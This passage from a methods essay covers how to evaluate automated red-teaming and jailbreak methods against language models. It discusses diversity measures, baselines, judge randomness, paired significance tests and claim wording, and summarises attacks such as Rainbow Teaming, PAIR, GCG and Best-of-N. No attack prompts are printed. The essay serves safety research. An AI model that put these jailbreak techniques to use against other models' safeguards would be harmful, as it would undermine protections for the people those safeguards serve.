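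The mean distance also hides repetition. Suppose 100 attacks consist of 50 copies each of two prompts that are 0.8 apart. Their mean pairwise distance is 0.40. A set of 100 different prompts, all 0.3 apart, has a lower mean of 0.30.

A third approach sorts attacks into categories and counts how many the method covers. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used a grid of 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six prompt lengths. An evolutionary search filled 36 cells, and a cell counted as filled even if the target refused. One prompt for each of the 36 pairs of strategy and encoding would also fill 36 cells, with 36 target calls instead of the roughly 900 that the search made on most targets. Mitra didn't run this or any other baseline.

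*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps the best prompt for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, but nearly identical prompts can fill different cells of this grid. When the team removed a filter against prompts that were too similar to their predecessors, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

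The most useful figure for a developer is the number of distinct failures after merging duplicates. Software testers also have to merge duplicates, because one defect can cause many crashes. For *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026), one researcher grouped the crash reports by underlying defect and a second checked the groups, because automatic crash signatures can badly overcount or undercount defects. The cause of a jailbreak is harder to identify, but two people can still judge whether the same fix would probably stop two different attacks.

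The same paper reports an effective number of defects, which is low if one defect accounts for most successes. The usual formula is 1 / Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of successes that belong to defect k. With 57 successes from one defect and one from each of three others, there are four defects, but the effective number is only 1.1.

A fair comparison of variety should leave out failed attacks, and doing so can lower variety scores. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that an attacker model's successful attacks were less varied than its attacks as a whole.

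### The winner can change with the number of attempts

Suppose the librarian groups successful attacks by the weakness they exploit. Method A succeeds in 60% of its attempts but can exploit only four weaknesses, each in 15% of attempts. Method B succeeds in 12% of its attempts, spread evenly over 12 weaknesses, so it exploits each in 1% of attempts. After n attempts, the expected numbers of distinct weaknesses are

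- A: 4 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)
- B: 12 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Attempts | Successes, A | Successes, B | Distinct weaknesses, A | Distinct weaknesses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 30 | 6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 12 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 300 | 60 | 4.0 | 11.9 |

A always has five times as many successes as B, but B overtakes it in distinct weaknesses after about 40 attempts. A paper should therefore plot distinct weaknesses against target calls, as it would for the success rate. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), for example, the number of combinations of risk and strategy kept growing as the system generated more samples, so any single coverage figure depends on when the researchers stopped.

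Comparing equal numbers of successes measures how varied they are, but ignores how many attempts each method needs to get them. Twelve successes from each method would cover about 3.9 weaknesses for A and 7.8 for B, so B's successes are more varied. But B needs 100 attempts to get twelve successes, while A needs 20.

Real counts can be too small for either comparison. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one version of an attack agent found five attacks of a single type, and a group of agents found two attacks of two types. If the single agent had found one more attack of a new type, the two would have tied on the number of types.

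### Did anyone try plain sampling?

A language model given a list of topics can write varied prompts without any search or training. The obvious baseline is therefore the method's own attacker model, given the same topics and the same number of attempts.

Rainbow Teaming has such a baseline. The other two influential methods from 2024 train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model produce a varied list of goals, then rewarded the attacker for pursuing each goal in different styles.

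Two papers continue this work. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward, so that it doesn't settle on a single best one. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measures how much variety an attacker loses when its training rewards only success.

| | Plain sampling from the same attacker model | List of topics | Equal attempts |
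|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, risk categories and styles | Apparently |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | No, only general instructions | Apparently |
| Beutel and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the same goals | Yes, but with temperature 0 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Unclear | None in the main text | Yes, 1,024 each |
| Tava | Yes | Yes, the same 26 requests | Yes, eight per request |

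The baseline in *Rainbow Teaming* writes each prompt from scratch instead of modifying an earlier one. It had a lower success rate than the full method on Llama 2 7B. In a separate experiment on finding trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, the baseline filled 90% of the grid and the full method filled 97%. Modifying earlier prompts helped, but most of the coverage came from the list of categories.

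Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 harmful requests. According to one judge, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 and PAIR on 11, although PAIR had twice as many prompts. This is good evidence of a higher success rate, but PAIR is a weak baseline for variety because its inventors designed it to pursue one request at a time.

The plain-sampling baseline in the curiosity paper was also weak because the attacker was GPT-2, a small model that its developers hadn't trained to follow instructions. In further tests on two targets, Hong and colleagues report about 50,000 unique successful prompts for their method and about 500 for the others, but they counted two prompts as different even if only one character differed. Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one published example, the judge gives a 99% probability of being toxic to a Llama 2 reply explaining that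 a cat can't be a friend because it isn't sentient. A search that rewards novelty can end up collecting new kinds of false positives.

Beutel and colleagues came closer to a fair test. These are some of their results for jailbreaks:

| Method | Success rate | Mean distance | Mean distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
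| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain sampling has the most variety, but 99% of the attacks behind that score failed. It made ten attempts at each of 654 goals, so only about 65 succeeded. It would have been fairer to compare the variety of 65 successful attacks from each method. The temperature of 0 also wasted many of the baseline's attempts, since in several examples from a related experiment its tenth attack is identical to its first.

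Measures of variety can also miss similarities that people notice. Beutel and colleagues found the curiosity method's attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". Their own attacker often ignored its goals, and their full method had a success rate of 3% when they counted only responses that met the assigned goal. Counting the goals on the list would therefore greatly overstate how many kinds of failure the method found.

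Kwon and colleagues count distinct successes by merging attacks whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.7. On the model used in training, their method found 134 distinct attacks, and an earlier version of the same approach found about 18. A baseline called ICL, which probably stands for in-context learning (showing an untrained model some examples), found 21.

On gpt-oss-20B, which played no part in the training, the gap nearly disappeared:

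| Attacks on gpt-oss-20B | Successes out of 1,024 | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | About 90 | 78 |
| Kwon and colleagues' method | About 520 | 90 |

The lead of 12 is smaller than the variation between runs of the new method. Most of ICL's successes were distinct, so another thousand attempts would probably have added many more, while the new method's successes already contained a lot of repetition. A comparison with 2,000 attempts each might well have had a different winner.

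Kwon and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which they trained the target to refuse one method's attacks and then attacked it with another method. After the target was trained on the earlier version's attacks, 22.5% of the new method's attacks still succeeded. When the two methods were swapped, only 0.03% did. This suggests that the new method covers more weaknesses, and the result doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. Anyone who repeats the test should check that the trained target still answers ordinary requests, because a target that refuses everything would make any set of attacks look comprehensive.

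Tava uses plain sampling from the untrained attacker as the baseline in its variety score. It divides the mean distance between the trained attacker's prompts for the same request by the same figure for the untrained attacker. After 24 rounds of training, the three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the success rate on a single attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Early in training, two of the runs had scored 1.41 and 1.66, so a paper that stopped there could have reported that training increases variety. However, the score includes failed attacks, and Tava chose when to stop after seeing intermediate results.

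### Give both attackers the same instructions

Plain sampling depends heavily on the attacker model's instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples and how precisely they named the harm.

The team then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three areas of risk at three levels of precision, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them with PAIR against five open models. The attacker, search settings and judge stayed the same. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

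| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% | 150.9 |
| Precision: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% | 26.4 |
| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% | 11.3 |
| Definition of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% | 4.1 |

The statistic measures how much worse a regression model fits without that property, after allowing for differences between targets, areas of risk and original instructions. The first three effects have p-values below 0.001, and the last has a p-value of 0.042. The pattern also held when a frontier model was the attacker or the target.

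The evidence is strongest for precision, which the team varied deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their apparent effects may be due to something else in those texts. The regression also has no term for the 45 individual versions. Prompts from the same version probably resemble one another, which would make the p-values too small.

Even so, if a new method's attacker gets examples and the baseline's attacker doesn't, the difference in instructions alone could produce a gap like the one between 21.7% and 14.4%.

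Feffer and colleagues measured success, not variety, but the problem is probably worse for variety. An attacker given a list of ten risk areas will cover more areas than one told only to cause harm. Both attackers should therefore get the same topics, examples, definitions and limits. If better instructions are part of the new method, the researcher should also give them to the baseline to show how much the rest of the method adds.

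### Three baselines for variety

The main baseline is plain sampling with topic prompts. The librarian could ask the untrained attacker model for 20 ways in which a chatbot might give away an ending, then have it write 50 prompts for each at a temperature above 0. Her new method would get the same list and the same 1,000 target calls. The same people would group the successes from both methods without knowing which method produced them. She would also report any training calls, since there can be many. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 attacks during training, and that budget would also allow a lot of plain sampling.

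A second baseline is everything the existing methods find together, because a developer who already runs several tools wants to know what another one would add. Suppose the librarian's older methods find ten weaknesses between them with 1,000 calls, and no single one finds more than six. Her new method finds eight with another 1,000 calls, but seven of those are among the ten. It finds more than any older method alone but adds only one weakness to their combined total. She should also give the older methods another 1,000 calls, since they might find two more. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* similarly measures novelty against its starting prompts, public benchmarks and known families of attack.

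The third baseline is a set of prompts written by people. A language model's list of topics may leave out the same things as the attacks another language model writes from it, and human prompts can reveal these gaps. Beutel and colleagues used a collection of human attacks as a source of varied goals, although the original prompts were unlikely to succeed. The librarian should therefore compare both the failures people tried to cause and those they achieved with the method's, using random samples of equal size. As with success rates, a claim to outperform human red teamers needs a live comparison.

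## Test the difference and word the claim

Even when two methods are tested under the same conditions, one may score higher by chance. Before claiming that a method is better, a researcher needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Where the luck comes from

Suppose the librarian picks 100 novels at random and her method extracts 60 culprits. Another 100 novels might have been easier. If she ran the method again on the same novels, the attacker model would write different prompts and the chatbot would give different answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of chance:

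total variance = variance between requests + average variance between runs on the same request.

She can reduce the second part by running the method several times on each novel and averaging the results, but she can reduce the first only by using more novels. If she repeats the test on the same 100 novels and reports how much the results vary, that figure leaves out the variation that comes from which novels she happened to choose.

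Wang also gives a rule of thumb for comparing two language models on the same n questions: the standard error of the gap is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate. A gap of about twice that is unlikely to be luck. At a success rate of 50%, this means about 14 points with 50 requests, 7 with 200 and 3 with 1,000. The rule comes from tests of abilities such as programming and mathematics, where similar models tend to fail on the same questions. Two attacks may share fewer failures, in which case the gap would need to be larger.

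Many tests of attacks are small. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. They also acknowledge that small tests can be reasonable, because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, and 50 requests can be enough to show a large effect.

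The usual formula for such an interval, the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, understates the uncertainty in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For an attack with no successes in 50 requests, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 7%.

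Related requests add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If one trick works on a whole detective series, 20 novels from that series aren't 20 independent tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem with paraphrases of the same question by resampling whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. The librarian could resample whole series. Likewise, five runs on each of 100 novels still give a sample of only 100 novels.

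Testing more requests doesn't reduce errors that affect all of them. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a competent researcher might choose, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. On Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%.

### Ten verdicts and 400 break-ins

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) open with an illustration, a jailbreak prompt that works in only five of ten attempts although its method has a published ASR of 80%. For their main measurement, they tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, and counted a success only if the judge gave the verdict "harmful" ten times out of ten. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in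 the judge. This is a separate problem from prompts failing when they are resent, as many Best-of-N prompts do.

Monteuuis and his co-authors also repeated the attacks with five random seeds. Success rates usually differed by at most 20 points between seeds, but in one case by 50. These figures are rough, because the main text mentions a set of only ten prompts, where one changed result moves the rate by 10 points. An appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts, but the prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. Even so, a paper should report the judge's temperature and how many verdicts a success requires. Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdicts more repeatable but doesn't make them more accurate.

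The outcome of a whole attack also varies from run to run. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. For each model, the instructions and the server's three weak services stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen2.5-Coder in 25. Someone who ran GPT-4o-mini only three times would see three full successes about 18% of the time and no full successes about 9% of the time.

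Anthropic's servers were also overloaded during part of the test, which cut 39 of the Claude runs short. On one of the three services, Claude's success rate was 84% in the first 50 runs and 54% in the last 50. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference, was 0.002. If a researcher had tested a new method in the first 50 runs and an equally good older one in the last 50, the new method would have appeared to lead by a statistically significant 30 percentage points.

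Erdem first recorded the server errors as refusals by Claude, and discovered the mistake by checking the full logs. Claude's full success rate is 61% if the runs interrupted by these errors count as failures and 100% if Erdem leaves them out, because every other run succeeded. It is better to repeat interrupted runs, and to alternate between methods so that an outage affects both.

### A paired test

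Researchers normally run both methods on the same requests, so they can compare the results request by request. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tests a defence by running the same attack tasks with and without it. The paper notes that a test for unrelated samples would be inappropriate for such data, and it applies McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the two results differ.

Suppose a new method succeeds on 192 of 200 requests and an older one on 183, a gap of 4.5 points:

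| | Older method succeeds | Older method fails |
|---|---|---|
| New method succeeds | 180 | 12 |
| New method fails | 3 | 5 |

The methods disagree on 15 requests, and the new one wins 12 of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + C(15, 2) + C(15, 3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035.

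Now suppose the totals are the same but the methods disagree on 25 requests, 17 to 8. The same calculation gives a higher p-value (p ≈ 0.11), because a lead of nine is less surprising in 25 coin tosses than in 15. The gap is 4.5 points in both cases, but only the first result is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

A paper should also give a confidence interval for the gap. It is roughly 1 to 8 points in the first case and −0.4 to 9 in the second. The second interval includes a lead of several points, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equally good. A researcher who wants to claim equal success with fewer resources should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then show that the interval excludes a larger one.

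With one run per request, McNemar's test accounts for both the choice of requests and the variation between runs, as long as the runs are independent. They aren't independent if the method first trains an attacker or builds a library of strategies, because one lucky training run helps with every request. In that case, the researcher should repeat the training or library building with several seeds.

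The threshold also has to be stricter when a paper makes many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models in 45 pairs and divides the threshold by 45, which gives 0.0011. Erdem used a slightly less strict correction for 37 tests, which raised one p-value from 0.009 to 0.052.

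### Publish the result for every request

Readers can't do a paired test if a paper publishes only the totals. With 192 and 183 successes, the methods might disagree on as few as nine requests or as many as 25, so p could be anywhere between 0.004 and 0.11.

Beyer and colleagues had this problem when they checked OpenAI's claim that o1 was better than rival models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They had to estimate the results by counting pixels in a published chart. Of 250 harmless requests, o1 handled about 232 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222. An unpaired test gave p ≈ 0.12, so they concluded that the public data didn't establish that o1 was better on harmless requests. But both models had received the same requests, and a paired test could have given a p-value anywhere from 0.002 to 0.18, depending on how their errors overlapped.

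For the harmful requests, o1's lead was significant with an automated judge (p ≈ 0.004) but not with human labels (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal tests do support its overall conclusion.

Some gaps are large enough to be statistically significant however much the two methods' successes overlap. In the first comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the rates were 64% and 32% on 50 requests, so a paired test would give p ≈ 0.03 at most. They still present their results only as observed rates, because they didn't repeat the full experiment.

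*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file format in which a summary can link to the individual prompts, outputs and scores. Publishing successful attack prompts could help attackers, but a paired test doesn't need them. Researchers can instead publish an identifier for each request and, for each method, the verdict, number of target calls, seed and any errors. Readers can also use this file to draw budget curves and see whether one category of request accounts for most of the lead.

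### When there is no room to improve

If the older method succeeds on 195 of 200 requests, no new method can have a significant lead over it. Even a method that succeeded on all 200 would beat it on only five requests, which gives p ≈ 0.06, and a significant lead requires at least six. With 50 requests, the same problem begins when the older method succeeds on 45, or 90%.

Ceiling effects can easily occur with current attacks. In the comparison of 11 attacks at equal numbers of target calls, ReNeLLM averaged 99.4% on one set of requests after 100 calls, but only 40.4% after one. A new method could show an improvement after one call but hardly any after 100.

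A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two versions of a defence, and one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded against either. The paper marks this result as saturated because it is not evidence that the two versions are equally strong.

The researcher can avoid a ceiling by using development results to choose a harder target, harder requests or a smaller budget. Keeping only the requests on which the baseline failed is unfair. Suppose two identical methods each have a 50% chance of success on every request. If the researcher keeps only the baseline's failures, the baseline scores 0% on them and the other method scores about 50%. The baseline needs a fresh run on the selected requests.

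### An invented claim from start to finish

In this invented example, a paper presents a new refinement method for making library chatbots reveal the culprit in a novel. It reports that the new method succeeded on 160 of 200 novels (80%) and an older refinement method on 110 (55%), and it describes the new method as "substantially more effective".

The appendix shows that the two methods were tested differently. The new method called the target up to 40 times per novel, and the judge, a script that looked for the culprit's name, checked every response. The older method called the target ten times, and the judge checked only the last response. The inventors had also tried 40 versions of their own method on the same 200 novels, but they ran the older method with its default settings. A reviewer asks them to correct these points in turn.

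| Correction | New method | Older method | What the paper may still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 (80%) | 110 (55%) | The script accepted more of the new method's results |
| Judge all the older method's responses too | 160 (80%) | 128 (64%) | The script still favours the new method, which has four times as many calls |
| Use a better judge, checked on both methods | 146 (73%) | 120 (60%) | The new method extracts more culprits from these novels with four times as many calls |
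| Allow both methods 40 calls | 146 (73%) | 130 (65%) | With equal calls, it leads an untuned baseline on the novels used to develop it |
| Tune both equally and test them on 200 new novels | 142 (71%) | 133 (66.5%) | It extracted nine more culprits in this test |

A significance test alone would not have revealed the problem. The original gap of 50 novels gives p < 0.0001 no matter how the successes overlap. The difference between the two procedures was real, but most of it came from the conditions. The contribution of each correction depends on the order in which the corrections are applied, so the inventors can't conclude that the counting rule accounted for exactly nine points.

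In the final test, the gap is again 4.5 points, but the evidence is weaker than in either of the earlier examples because the methods disagree more often. They disagree on 55 novels, split 32 to 23. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.28, and the interval for the gap is about −3 to 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the inventors would need about 1,060 novels with one run of each method per novel. Several runs per novel would reduce that number.

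Suppose the budget curves show a different advantage, with the new method leading by 48% to 36% after five calls (42 disagreements in its favour and 18 against, p ≈ 0.003). The inventors noticed this only after looking at all 40 budgets, so the p-value overstates the evidence. They can report the lead as something to test on new novels. If it holds there, they may claim that the method works better with five calls, which is useful to know for a chatbot that blocks suspicious users quickly.

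### A checklist for authors and reviewers

| | Authors should report | Reviewers should look more closely if |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the method is meant to be more successful, more efficient, more varied or better than people | The evidence concerns a different advantage |
| Threat model | The attacker's access, knowledge and limits | The new method gets scores or information that the baselines don't |
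| Requests | Their source, number and selection | The target answers many of them without an attack |
| Target | Version, dates, system prompt, filters and temperature | The methods ran at different times |
| Counting rule | Responses per request and how they become one result | One method has many chances and another has one |
| Judge | Version, instructions, temperature and error rates for each method | Nobody checked a sample by hand |
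| Baselines | The strongest published method, plain repetition, Best-of-N, templates and an ablation | The paper compares the method only with its own earlier version |
| Budget | Target calls, attacker calls, computation and preparation | There is a result for only one budget |
| Attacker model | The model and instructions for each method | The baseline has a weaker model or shorter instructions |
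| Tuning and adaptation | Trials, data and working hours for each method | Only the baselines have default settings |
| Final test | Requests and targets that played no part in development | The best of many versions has no separate test |
| Uncertainty | A paired test, an interval and the number of comparisons | There are no results for individual requests |
| Errors | Interrupted runs, retries and exclusions | One method has many more of them |
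| People, if included | Their skill, number, pay, time and access | The "people" are stored prompts |
| Variety, if claimed | Distinct successes after merging duplicates | There is no plain sampling from the same attacker model |

### Three sentences, from narrow to broad

The wording should also specify which version of the method produced the result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of an attack called bijection learning on Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests, about five times the typical rate. Researchers who report only the 81% should attribute it to that variant and say how many others were tried.

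The inventors of the library method could consider these three sentences:

1. "With up to 40 calls per novel, version 3 of our method extracted the culprit from 142 of 200 novels and the tuned baseline from 133." This needs accurate logs, a judge checked on both methods and a full description of the conditions. The final test supports it.

2. "Against this chatbot, our method succeeds on more detective novels than the tuned baseline within 40 calls." This also needs novels that represent the wider class, equal tuning and a paired test on unseen novels with an interval above zero. The final test doesn't support it, because the interval includes zero.

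3. "Our method is more effective than existing black-box attacks on current chatbots." This needs the strongest published and simple baselines, tuned and adapted with equal care, and a lead at the budgets that real attackers can afford. It also needs several new chatbots, which the inventors should choose before seeing any results. Thousands of novels can't make up for having few chatbots. If each chatbot counts as one trial, a lead on all five of five gives p ≈ 0.06, and even six out of six would be good evidence only if the six were typical of the chatbots people use.
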